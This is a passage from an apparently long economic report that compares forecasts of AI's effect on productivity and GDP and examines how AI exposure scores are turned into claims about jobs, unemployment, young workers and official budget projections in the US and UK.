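Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent is probably too high, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He counts a task as easy if it has a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and outcome, such as boiling an egg or writing a standard piece of code. Finding the cause of a patient's persistent cough is hard to learn, because the answer depends on many details of the case and there is no large set of confirmed answers to learn from. On hard tasks, AI has to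 learn by copying what people do, and he expects it to do about as well as the average person, which limits the saving.

To separate easy tasks from hard ones, he and a research assistant sorted the verbs in O\*NET's task descriptions. They classed computing and recording, which take up much of a payroll clerk's day, as easy, and advising and instructing as hard. They also classified O\*NET's broader work activities and 500 exposed tasks by hand, then trained a model to sort the rest. Weighted by wages, about 73 percent of the exposed work was easy.

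Acemoglu assumed that AI saves 7 percent of labour costs on hard tasks, half of what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in customer service. Easy tasks then make up 3.3 percent of GDP with a saving of 14.4 percent, and hard tasks make up 1.3 percent with a saving of 3.7 percent, so the total gain falls to 0.53 percent. He says the 7 percent is a guess, because firms had hardly used AI for hard tasks, but it has little effect on the total. If AI saved nothing on hard tasks, the gain would still be about 0.48 percent, so the low estimate comes from the inputs that apply to all the tasks.

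### From TFP to GDP

TFP forecasts are not directly comparable with forecasts of GDP or labour productivity, because a rise in TFP usually leads firms to invest more, and the extra equipment raises output further. If the capital stock grows in step with output, GDP rises by the TFP gain divided by labour's share of income. With Acemoglu's figures, this means multiplying by about 1.75, so a TFP gain of 0.66 percent becomes a GDP gain of 1.16 percent, and 0.53 percent becomes 0.93 percent. He estimates a GDP gain of up to 1.56 percent if firms invest as much as they did with earlier kinds of automation.

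A GDP forecast can therefore be nearly twice as large as a TFP forecast based on the same assumptions about AI. The GDP forecast can also overstate how much better off people are, because households give up some consumption to pay for the extra investment.

### Other forecasters, other inputs

The Penn Wharton Budget Model uses Acemoglu's formula and data but finds that 40 percent of the economy is exposed, twice his figure. The difference comes mostly from how they interpret GPT-4's five-step scale. The middle step covers tasks that AI could do 50 to 90 percent of, and Eloundou and colleagues scored it 0.5 for convenience. Acemoglu took 0.5 to mean that AI could do half the task, and excluded it. Penn Wharton follows the original definition, so Acemoglu's 20 percent looks like a mistake rather than a cautious choice. Changing the exposure figure alone to 40 percent in his formula doubles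 his result to 1.3 percent.

Penn Wharton keeps the 23 percent from the computer vision study. It adds a term for the speed of adoption, based on earlier technologies such as personal computers and the internet, and assumes that labour savings will grow from 25 to 40 percent over the coming decades. It projects that TFP will be 1.5 percent higher by 2035 and 3.7 percent higher by 2075. The boost to growth peaks at about 0.2 percentage points a year in the early 2030s and then fades, because a cost saving raises output only once. In a very preliminary estimate, Penn Wharton found that AI could reduce US deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035.

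Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, also used Acemoglu's formula with mostly different numbers. They multiplied an exposed share of 60 percent by a profitable share of 50 percent, a labour saving of 40 percent and a labour share of 57 percent, and got 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. Their lowest and highest plausible figures for each input gave 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. Their preferred result is ten times Acemoglu's, although no single input is more than about three times his.

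Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, multiply exposure, adoption and a productivity gain within each industry and then combine the industries. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, assume that AI makes exposed tasks 30 percent more productive. They count the whole 30 percent as a gain in TFP, reasoning that a worker who finishes sooner also frees up the computer and the office space. Acemoglu counts only the labour saved. The OECD's choice is reasonable because employers can probably give up some office space over ten years, but it roughly doubles the saving per task compared with counting labour alone.

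The OECD measures adoption by the share of firms that use AI in their core business. It assumes this share will grow along the paths that electricity, computers and mobile phones followed, reaching 30 to about 60 percent by 2034 in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Germany. In this forecast, AI adds 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and the United Kingdom. It adds only 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan, which have less finance, software and professional work and which the OECD expects to adopt AI more slowly. The top of the American range is about what information technology added during the boom of the 1990s. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) puts the American gain in total factor productivity (TFP) growth at 0.3 to 0.7 points a year.

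*Miracle or Myth*, the OECD's earlier US forecast by Filippucci, Gal and Schief, supplements Hulten's theorem with a model of many industries, based on Baqaee and Farhi's, in which prices change and workers move. If customers buy little more of what AI makes cheaper, and workers and capital cannot move, the total gain is smaller than the sum of the gains in each industry. The paper forecasts that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to TFP growth a year.

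In one of the first big forecasts, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs (2023) estimated in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* that AI could eventually raise annual world GDP by 7 percent. Acemoglu reports their US figure as 1.5 percentage points of productivity growth a year for ten years. The bank's economists also start from exposed tasks, but they did not derive their estimate from Hulten's theorem. According to Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, AI could eventually automate about 25 percent of labour tasks in advanced economies.

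That is close to Acemoglu's 20 percent, so the exposed share cannot explain why the forecast is so much higher. If the whole gain came from those tasks, firms would have to cut the labour they need for them by about 55 percent on average. In Acemoglu's calculation the cut is 6 percent, because firms use AI for only 23 percent of the exposed tasks and save 27 percent of the labour on each. Goldman Sachs' later article forecasts a much smaller boost to US GDP growth, 0.4 percentage points by 2034.

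The most recent of these estimates comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier IMF work that puts the UK's TFP gain at 0.1 to 0.5 percent a year, about the same as for the United States and above the European average. Almost two-thirds of British workers are in exposed occupations, and pay is fairly high, so employers save more when AI takes over some of the work.

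Bellon and colleagues treat adoption as something policy can change. In their model, firms decide whether to adopt AI, and halving regulatory constraints while training more people in AI skills would raise the output gains by two-thirds. They also misread Aghion and Bunel, whom they cite for the claim that AI could support 23 to 80 percent of tasks. In Aghion and Bunel's paper, that range is the share of exposed tasks that would be profitable to do with AI, not the share of all tasks that are exposed.

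The table puts the inputs side by side, with results as the total gain over about ten years.

| Forecast | Share of work exposed | Share of exposed work done with AI | Saving on that work | Gain in TFP over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, US | 20% | 23% | 14% of all costs (27% of labour costs) | 0.66% |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, US | 40% | 23%, phased in | 25% of labour costs, rising to 40% | 1.5% |
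| Filippucci and colleagues, US, earlier forecast | roughly 35–50%, worked back from the results | 23–40% of firms | 30% | 2.5–6% |
| Filippucci and colleagues, US, G7 forecast | varies by industry, from about 10% to 80% | 30% to about 60% of firms | 30% | 3–7% |
| Aghion and Bunel, US | 60% | 50% | 23% of all costs (40% of labour costs) | 6.8% |
| Hatzius and colleagues, US | 25% | combined with the saving | about 55% of labour, worked back from the result | about 15%, in labour productivity |
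| Bellon and colleagues, UK | almost two-thirds of workers, by occupation | depends on policy | 15–55% per task, from experiments | 1–5% |

### Which input matters most

Forecasts disagree most about how much of the economy AI will affect, which is the exposed share multiplied by the share of that work done with AI. Among the forecasts that give both figures, the affected share ranges from 4.6 percent of the economy (Acemoglu) to 30 percent (Aghion and Bunel), while the saving on affected work ranges only from 14 to 30 percent. Acemoglu tested a higher labour saving and a higher profitable share, and each raised his estimate only to about 0.9 percent. He concluded that only a larger share of affected tasks would make a sizable difference.

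Aghion and Bunel's forecast is ten times Acemoglu's because moderate differences in their inputs multiply. Their exposed share is 3 times his, their profitable share is 2.2 times his, and their labour saving is 1.5 times his. Their labour share is also slightly higher.

The exposed share contributes most to that gap, and it is Aghion and Bunel's weakest number. Their 60 percent comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023), who rated occupations by the abilities they require, as Felten's index does. Bellon and colleagues cite the same research for the share of workers in exposed occupations, which differs from the share of work that is exposed. Counting all the work in an exposed occupation as exposed overstates the share. Using Penn Wharton's 40 percent instead lowers Aghion and Bunel's result from 6.8 to 4.6 percent.

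Forecasts can differ widely even when their adoption figures match. In the OECD's low scenario, 23 percent of firms use AI, the same number as Acemoglu's profitable share, but the gain is 2.5 percent, almost four times his. The difference comes from a higher exposed share and from counting the full 30 percent as a saving. The adoption figures also measure different things, since Acemoglu's is a share of tasks and the OECD's is a share of firms. The OECD assumes that firms using AI apply it to every exposed task. If they apply it to only some, the OECD's figures are too high.

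### The dispute over low inputs

Acemoglu regards his inputs as generous. Fewer than 1.5 percent of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and small and medium-sized firms, which do many of the exposed tasks, tend to be slow to adopt. Firms also have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology, and he cites research suggesting that this can take 20 years or more with digital technology. The 2019 figure is out of date, since Bellon and colleagues report that 36 percent of US businesses used AI in mid-2025. But a business counts as a user even if it uses AI for very little, so his point about reorganisation still holds.

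The dispute over the 23 percent is mostly about costs. Aghion and Bunel point out that Svanberg and colleagues calculated it from current costs, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI gets no cheaper. If the cost of AI fell by 22 percent a year, the rate one study found for computing power, the profitable share would reach about 50 percent within ten years. If the cost halved each year, the share would reach about 80 percent.

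Acemoglu replies that cheaper chips do not make AI cheaper at the same rate, because firms also have to pay for data and programming. He considers a 10 percent annual fall in costs "quite aggressive", and even that would raise the profitable share only to 30 percent. In a Goldman Sachs report (2024), the bank's analyst Jim Covello doubted that costs would fall as much as many people expect, while his colleague Joseph Briggs was more optimistic.

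Aghion and Bunel have the stronger argument. Acemoglu's main estimate allows for no fall in costs, though he may be right that they fall more slowly than chip prices. His figure for the share of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate also comes from computer vision. Language models are probably cheaper to introduce, since a payroll office can use a chatbot without installing cameras or building its own system. Combining Penn Wharton's exposed share of 40 percent with a profitable share of 50 percent, and keeping Acemoglu's saving of 14.4 percent, gives a TFP gain of 2.9 percent over ten years. That is more than four times Acemoglu's estimate but less than half of Aghion and Bunel's.

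Critics also object to what the formula leaves out. Acemoglu lists several ways AI could raise productivity, but his estimate covers only two: taking over tasks and helping people with tasks they already do. He leaves out improvements to work that machines already do, because he thinks generative AI affects different tasks. He also leaves out scientific discoveries, which he did not expect to have large effects within ten years. Aghion and Bunel leave out AI's effect on research too, so they say their estimate may be a lower bound. Making a task cheaper raises output once, but if AI helps people find new ideas faster, it could raise the growth rate permanently. Aghion and Bunel also warn that a few large companies control much of the data and computing power AI needs, which could hold growth back.

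New tasks are the other large omission. Acemoglu accepts that they could raise productivity more than all the savings on existing tasks, but warns that some would be harmful, such as making deepfakes or designing more addictive social media. To show how large the harm could be, he used an experiment in which college students valued their own access to TikTok and Instagram at an average of $53 a month, but would have paid an average of $19 a month to have everyone in their network, including themselves, leave. He therefore assumed $19 of harm for every $53 of revenue, and calculated that harmful uses of AI could add 2 percent to GDP while making people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72 percent of their consumption.

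Acemoglu calls the calculation very speculative. It assumes that new uses of AI would do as much harm per dollar as social media, and it does not quantify the useful new tasks that AI might create.

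## How exposure scores are turned into claims about jobs

Most published claims about jobs are counts of the workers in occupations with exposure scores above a chosen threshold. These counts are easy to mistake for predictions of job losses.

### The share of jobs exposed

The most quoted share comes from the IMF. *Gen-AI* (2024) estimates that AI would affect about 40 percent of jobs worldwide and 60 percent in advanced economies, where more people work in offices. It uses Felten's index, which ranks occupations by the abilities they require. The ranking doesn't determine which occupations count as exposed, so the totals depend on the cutoff the IMF chose. The 60 percent figure does not mean that AI can do 60 percent of the work, or any particular share of the tasks in 60 percent of jobs.

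The IMF then divides the exposed jobs by complementarity, its estimate of how likely AI is to help the worker rather than take over the work. The rating depends on the job's setting, including how much responsibility the worker has for others, how critical the decisions are and how serious a mistake would be. A judge and a payroll clerk both spend much of the day on documents that a language model could read, but few people would let a model pass sentence unsupervised. The judge's job therefore has high complementarity, while the clerk's probably has low. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) gives the IMF's split for three groups of workers.

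| | High exposure, high complementarity | High exposure, low complementarity | Low exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 35% | 32% | 33% |
| United States | 30% | 30% | 41% |
| Advanced economies, average | 26% | 32% | 42% |

British ministers often hear that their workforce is unusually exposed to AI, at around 70 percent against 60 percent elsewhere. All of the extra exposure is in jobs where the IMF expects AI to help workers. The share of British workers in jobs that AI might take over is 32 percent, the same as the average for advanced economies. This is reassuring only if the complementarity ratings, which separate the two groups of jobs, are right. The ratings mostly reflect how willing people are to let AI work alone, and they could change if rules or attitudes did. They do not measure how much more a judge, for example, would get done with AI.

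The UK government warns that nobody has extensively checked exposure indices against real outcomes, and calls the figures indicative. It correctly describes the IMF's measure in one place as a match between AI and human abilities, but elsewhere describes it as the share of a job's tasks that AI could in theory carry out, which the index does not measure. Readers who see only the second description will think the 70 percent figure is a much stronger claim than it is.

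The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, bases its global exposure index on tasks instead of abilities. For the 2025 edition, ILO researchers scored tasks' exposure to generative AI by combining a survey of workers, expert opinion and a language model's predictions. They then grouped occupations by their average score and how much scores vary within each one. A clerk's job falls in the most exposed group if nearly all its tasks score high. When some tasks score high and others low, the ILO expects AI to change the job but still leave work for a person. About a quarter of the world's workers are in occupations with some exposure, but only 3.3 percent are in the most exposed group.

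The ILO's estimate of 25 percent and the IMF's estimate of 40 percent are both global and cover about the same period. They differ because the ILO and the IMF count different things, not because either made a mistake. But a minister could cite 40, 25 or 3.3 percent as "the share of jobs exposed to AI" and have an official source for each.

### The BLS categories

BLS took a different approach in August 2026 and published no share at all. It put 831 occupations into four categories of AI exposure: low, moderate, high and very high. BLS built the categories in five steps:

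1. It took five existing indices. Three describe what AI could do: Felten's, the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, and a similar set by Andrea Eisfeldt and colleagues. The other two, from Anthropic and Microsoft, describe what people use AI for.
2. It replaced each score with a percentile rank, the share of occupations that score lower on the same index. Eloundou and colleagues published six versions of their scores, so BLS ranked occupations on all six and took the median.
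3. It filled gaps by predicting the missing ranks from the other indices and the type of occupation. This affected 211 of 4,155 ranks.
4. It took the median of the three ranks for what AI could do, and separately the median of the two ranks for recorded use.
5. It used a clustering algorithm, a program that groups similar items, to sort the occupations into four categories by those two medians.

Suppose payroll clerks rank at 0.80 on Felten's index, 0.85 on the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, and 0.90 on Eisfeldt's. Their median for what AI could do is 0.85. If they rank at 0.70 on Anthropic's measure and 0.60 on Microsoft's, their median for recorded use is 0.65, the average of the two. The algorithm then groups them with occupations whose two medians are similar to theirs.

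Using five indices makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but three of them use or build on the 2023 definition of exposure from Eloundou and colleagues. Eisfeldt and colleagues gave that rubric to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and Anthropic counts a task only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as exposed. The median of three indices will therefore tend to be closer to the two that share this definition than to Felten's.

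Ranking also removes all information about the level of exposure. If AI became able to do twice as much of every job, each occupation would keep its rank and category. Ranking is sensible because the order of occupations is more reliable than the level of exposure, but it means no one can use the categories to calculate how many jobs AI will change.

BLS cautions that its exposure categories are not forecasts. It offers them to people planning careers, who mostly want to know whether AI would take over a job or help with it, but the categories do not distinguish between the two. A student who learns that payroll work has "very high" exposure cannot tell whether to avoid the job or learn to do it with AI.

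### The official job projections

On the same day, BLS published a jobs forecast that does not use the categories. In *Employment Projections* (2026), total employment grows 3.5 percent, from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035, after growing 10.9 percent in the previous ten years.

The slowdown has little to do with AI. BLS begins by projecting the labour force, which is growing more slowly as the population ages. It then assumes full employment in the final year, so the number of jobs roughly follows from the number of people who want to work. Finally, it divides the jobs among industries and occupations, mainly by extending past trends. AI can change the projected number of payroll clerks, but it can hardly change the total. Because the projection assumes full employment, the 176.2 million total is not evidence that AI will not cause mass unemployment.

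BLS also assumes that productivity will grow as it has in the past. It says that if AI made every industry more productive by the same amount, output would be higher but its employment figures would not change. If AI helped some industries more than others, jobs would move between them, but BLS has no data on how large those differences will be and considers guessing too speculative. It acknowledges that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than in the past.

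Within these limits, analysts do adjust projections for individual occupations to account for AI. BLS says they use exposure estimates to decide which occupations to study, and change a projection only when they find convincing evidence. In the 2024–34 projections, BLS expected AI to limit demand for graphic designers, interpreters, claims adjusters and customer service representatives, among others. It expected AI to save medical secretaries time too, but projected their employment to grow 4.2 percent because an ageing population needs more health care. Employment can therefore be projected to grow in one occupation and decline in another even when AI does much the same tasks in both.

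The adjustments have been small. BLS projected a 3.9 percent fall in office and administrative jobs for 2024–34 and a 4.0 percent fall, or 752,100 jobs, for 2025–35. It still expects computer and mathematical jobs to grow, but by 7.3 percent instead of 10.1 percent. AI also creates some of the projected jobs, because data centres need electricity and staff. BLS expects employment in computing infrastructure and related services to rise by 25.1 percent.

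Exposure scores are only weakly related to BLS's job projections. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic found that an occupation with 10 percentage points more observed exposure has projected growth 0.6 points lower, but they found no link using the scores of Eloundou and colleagues alone. They treat the first result as some support for their measure, but BLS analysts read the same AI research as everyone else, so the projections and the measure are not fully independent. In a similar comparison by Yin and Ogut, the link nearly halved after they corrected for who uses AI. Massenkoff and McCrory also point out that BLS's occupational forecasts have usually got the direction right but have added little predictive value beyond extending past trends.

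### Eighteen flagged occupations

In November 2024, BLS named 18 occupations it expected AI to affect, which together have about 10 million jobs. Their employment fell by 0.2 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 percent, according to *US is starting to see heavy job losses in roles exposed to AI*, a Bloomberg story in the Daily Herald. Excluding medical secretaries, their employment fell by 1.6 percent for the second year running.

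The occupations BLS flagged show almost no decline with medical secretaries included and a clear decline without them. BLS flagged medical secretaries too, so leaving them out afterwards makes its list look better than it was. But it makes sense to look at them separately, because the growth of health care would hide any effect of AI.

The losses were large compared with what BLS had projected. The table shows the falls that Bloomberg highlighted beside BLS's projections for the whole decade.

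| Occupation | BLS projection, 2024–34 | Change, May 2024 to May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | −153,700 (−5.5%) | −130,180 (−4.8%) |
| Secretaries, except legal, medical and executive | −30,800 (−1.6%) | −31,030 (−1.8%) |
| Wholesale and manufacturing sales representatives, except technical | +4,400 (+0.3%) | −28,670 (−2.3%) |

In one year, customer service employment fell by 85 percent of the decline projected for ten years, and employment of ordinary secretaries fell by the full projected amount. This does not prove the projections wrong, because the two columns come from different BLS series, the projections include self-employed people, and a bad year can be followed by better ones. These occupations were also chosen for the table because they had some of the largest falls. But if the same pace continues for two or three more years, the assumption of gradual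 change will have been wrong for these jobs.

The comparison doesn't show the cause. BLS chose occupations it expected to do poorly, and many kinds of office work were shrinking long before language models. To find out whether AI is responsible, researchers have to compare more and less exposed workers over time and account for other differences between them.

### Unemployment and job-finding

Most such comparisons find little effect on total employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

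The evidence on unemployment is harder to interpret because the answer depends on how narrowly researchers define the exposed group. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a briefing from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), uses Felten's index and finds that since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. Massenkoff and McCrory compared the top quarter of workers by observed exposure with workers whose score is zero, and found no significant difference either. They estimate that their method would detect a gap of about one point.

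Ahn and Carollo (2026), two Federal Reserve Board economists, matched the GPT-4 beta scores to workers in the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey used to calculate the US unemployment rate. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, they found that unemployment rose by 1.4 percentage points after late 2022 in occupations with at least 75 percent of tasks exposed, and by 0.4 points in occupations with less than half of their tasks exposed.

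These results are compatible. Ahn and Carollo's top group contains software developers, bookkeepers, data entry staff and a few others, and makes up only 4 percent of the labour force. A rise confined to that group would almost disappear in an average over a fifth or a quarter of all workers. The size of the gap between the most and least exposed groups is also uncertain, because some unemployed people have never had a job and so have no occupation to score. When Ahn and Carollo assigned scores to these people, unemployment in the least exposed group rose by 0.9 points instead of 0.4, which halves the gap.

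Their more useful finding is that, as unemployment rose, highly exposed workers became only slightly more likely to lose their jobs, but those without a job took longer to find one. Ahn and Carollo also sorted industries by adoption, measured as the share of job advertisements that list AI skills. From 2023 on, unemployed people from highly exposed occupations in high-adoption industries were 7.7 percentage points less likely to find work in a given month than those with low exposure in low-adoption industries. Within low-adoption industries, highly exposed people were 2.3 points less likely to find work than those with low exposure. The comparison adjusts for age, sex, education and the number of vacancies.

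That regression covers only the years since 2023, so it cannot show how much of the shortfall is new. From 2012 on, without adjustment, 22.9 percent of the same high-exposure, high-adoption group found work each month, against 28.5 percent of the low group. Much of the 7.7-point shortfall is probably an old difference between people who look for professional jobs and people who look for restaurant or building work. The stronger evidence is that the exposed group's job-finding rate has fallen further than other groups' rates since late 2022. Ahn and Carollo also see signs of recovery in the first half of 2026.

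They estimate that AI has raised the natural rate of unemployment, the rate that persists when the economy is neither booming nor in recession, by about 0.2 percentage points, "albeit with considerable uncertainty". Even if that is right, the effect is small compared with what a count of exposed jobs would suggest.

The weighted mix of exposure scores that Lund and colleagues recommend explains 29.8 percent of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations. But differences between occupations at one time don't show what changes AI has caused.

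### Young workers

The differences are clearest among people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided occupations into fifths by their GPT-4 beta scores. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths between November 2022 and June 2026, and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had also grown by 10 percent (89 percent of its starting level instead of 110).

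The 19 percent is therefore a gap between two groups, and only about half of it comes from an actual fall. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and has widened since. It comes mainly from reduced hiring and hardly at all from dismissals. Pay has not diverged in the same way.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records to separate occupations where people mostly hand work over to Claude from those where they mostly use it as a helper, a distinction that a simple exposure score doesn't make. In the ADP records, young people's employment fell in the first group and was flat or rising in the second. A cause unrelated to AI could explain this pattern only if it reduced the hiring of young office workers mainly in the jobs that Claude's users automate.

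Massenkoff and McCrory found a similar but less certain pattern in survey data. They estimate that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 start jobs in highly exposed occupations has been 14 percent lower since ChatGPT than in 2022, which is barely statistically significant, and they found no such drop for workers over 25. Unemployment among young people in exposed occupations did not rise, but someone who has never had a job and goes back to college does not count as unemployed.

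In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, revised in December 2026, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2025) built separate exposure scores for chatbots, for models that reason step by step and for AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own. They then compared occupations by how much their exposure rose from one stage to the next. The occupations with the largest rises did not lose workers overall, but the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 percent for each standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) in the rise of exposure. College graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs in these occupations. The same comparison for 2017 to 2022 shows no such pattern, so a long-running trend is a less likely explanation.

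Dominski and colleagues found the decline among young people without a college degree, in office and customer service jobs rather than technical ones, which contradicts the usual account of which young people are affected. Their conclusions have also changed with the data. In the July 2025 version, Dominski and Lee (2025) associated rising AI exposure with lower employment, especially in occupations that depend on complex reasoning. Because the findings changed this much within a year and a half, they are a weak basis for a ten-year plan.

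### Denmark

Exposure is only a guess at who uses AI, so studies of actual use are a useful check. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked Danish workers' and workplaces' use of AI to detailed official records. According to the UK government's summary, adopting AI had no measurable effect on earnings or hours, even among people who used it every day or started early. Workplaces that adopted AI did not create or cut jobs at a different rate from other workplaces. A second round of the study found near-universal use of chatbots in workplaces that support it, and still no measurable effect on earnings.

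The Danish results are the best evidence that exposure does not quickly lead to lost pay or jobs for people already in work. Experienced workers in the American ADP records have also done well. But hiring has declined in the American data, while job creation at the Danish workplaces has not changed. Danish employers may be behind American ones, or the American decline may have other causes.

### Interest rates, remote work and education

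Employers hire less when borrowing is expensive, and the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. The industries that react most to higher rates include information, finance and professional services, which also have many jobs exposed to AI.

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, using monthly unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to calculate the risk of claiming in 22 broad occupational groups. People in exposed occupations normally have a much lower risk than others, but this advantage began to shrink in early 2022. The risk for the most exposed groups then levelled off after ChatGPT's release, when an effect of AI should have grown. Exposure appeared to have a large effect after ChatGPT's release, but the effect was no longer significant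 once Frank and colleagues added interest rates to their model.

Frank and colleagues saw the same timing in about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward were less likely than earlier classes to start in exposed jobs, and the difference appeared before ChatGPT. Employers might have cut hiring early because they expected AI to improve, but the paper cites an experiment that counts against this explanation. In it, employers who saw evidence of what AI can do raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate, but did not change their hiring plans.

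The evidence on interest rates is strong for 2022 and 2023 but weaker for the period since. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the gap for young workers kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. Higher rates should also have affected older workers in the same occupations, but they did not. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that the insurance records omit many new graduates because they cannot claim benefits.

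Remote work is another possible cause. New employees learn more slowly when their colleagues work from home, so employers may prefer experienced people for jobs that can be done remotely, many of which are also exposed to AI. SIEPR cites new evidence that hiring for remote-friendly jobs has shifted towards experienced workers since the pandemic. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained after they allowed for remote work and interest rates, and when they excluded technology firms and computer occupations.

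Education is a greater difficulty, because the gap between exposed and unexposed occupations shrinks when the comparison is limited to occupations with similar levels of education. Young graduates may be struggling for some other reason, such as a surplus of graduates. Or AI may be hurting graduates in particular, since language models are good at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach. The payroll data cannot separate these explanations. The gap is also larger in the ADP payroll records than in national surveys. And exposed and unexposed occupations were already on somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic.

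British data have the same problem. The UK government cites a study in which job advertisements began to fall about seven months after ChatGPT's release, by 3.9 percent for each additional standard deviation of exposure to AI. They returned to their original level after around 20 months. Hospitality, which has little exposure, accounted for 53 percent of British job losses between October 2024 and August 2025.

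Interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom probably explain most of the early decline, and AI has probably contributed to the later one. SIEPR reports that after Brynjolfsson and colleagues added more controls, the fall among entry-level workers was not notable until 2024, when AI was far more capable and more firms used it. That timing fits an AI effect better than a fall beginning in 2022 would. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI has caused.

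### What became of the 47 percent

The best-known claim of this kind dates from 2013, long enough ago to check. Frey and Osborne estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 US occupations, and found that 47 percent of jobs were in occupations with a probability above 70 percent, which they called high risk. They gave no firm date but suggested a decade or two. Newspapers often reported the figure as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear.

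The United States had 147.7 million jobs in 2013 and 170.3 million in 2025. That growth rules out the newspapers' version of the claim. A fairer test of Frey and Osborne's version is whether the occupations they rated as high-risk shrank compared with the rest, because total employment could have grown even if computers took over many occupations and people moved to others.

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, followed 70 of the occupations from 2019 to 2024. On average, employment fell by 3 percent in the 36 high-risk occupations and by 6 percent in the 18 moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8 percent in the 16 low-risk ones. Wages rose by more than 20 percent in all three groups, with the largest increase in the high-risk group.

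Occupations varied widely around these averages. The number of telemarketers fell by 51 percent and the number of switchboard operators by 47 percent, as Frey and Osborne would have expected. But the largest increase, 131 percent, was also in the high-risk group, among fashion and other models. The averages count each occupation equally, regardless of size. Without models, the high-risk group's average decline would be about 6 percent, the same as the moderate group's.

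The ratings therefore had some success in separating occupations that would shrink from those that would grow, but a probability of 90 percent did not mean a worse outcome than one of 50 percent. The test is also limited, because the 70 occupations are those with the highest and lowest Microsoft Copilot scores, not a random sample, and the period includes the pandemic.

The Copilot scores did worse than the 2013 ratings at predicting which jobs would decline. Broady and colleagues found that employment rose by 4 percent in the occupations with the highest scores and fell by about 1 percent in those with the lowest. Most of the years they studied came before AI was in wide use, so the scores were unlikely to predict job losses correctly.

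Frey and Osborne's biggest error was thinking that creative and social intelligence would protect many occupations. They gave writers and authors only a 4 percent chance of computerisation, but writers now have one of the highest Copilot scores of any occupation. Employment of writers still grew by 4 percent between 2019 and 2024.

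## Which official forecasts rely on exposure scores, and why

Most official estimates of AI's effect on growth and jobs start from exposure scores. The forecasts that governments use to write budgets rely much less on these scores and mostly extend past trends. The two kinds of forecast are easy to confuse because budget forecasts now include some effect from AI, and ministers often quote AI estimates from organisations that do not write budgets.

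### Who calculates from scores and who does not

The OECD, the IMF and the ILO calculate their AI estimates from exposure scores, so different scores would give different results. The UK government's labour market assessment quotes the IMF's exposure figures rather than calculating its own estimates, so any faults in the underlying scores also affect the assessment. CBO, BLS and the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the forecasts for UK budgets, start from population and past productivity, then decide whether AI justifies changing their forecasts.

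| Body | What it estimates | Method |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | AI's addition to productivity growth in the G7 countries | Calculates from scores |
| IMF | Share of jobs worldwide that AI will affect | Calculates from scores |
| ILO | Share of the world's workers in exposed occupations | Calculates from scores |
| UK government | AI's effects on British workers | Quotes estimates that others calculated from scores |
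| BLS | US jobs by occupation in ten years | Extends trends, and uses scores to choose which occupations to study |
| CBO | US growth over ten years | Extends trends, with a small addition for AI |
| OBR | UK growth over five years | Extends trends by judgement, with a small addition for AI |

Exposure scores look dominant, at least among these American, British and international bodies, if each publication counts equally, but less important if the forecasts that affect taxes and spending count for more. A change in the ILO's share of exposed workers doesn't force any government to raise taxes. But according to the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), productivity growth half a percentage point slower than forecast could add £40 billion to government borrowing.

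### The CBO baseline

CBO builds its baseline from the number of people available to work and how much each can produce. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that real GDP will grow by an average of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. Growth in the output that the economy can sustain slows from 2.1 percent a year until 2030 to 1.8 percent after that, because CBO expects output per worker to grow more slowly.

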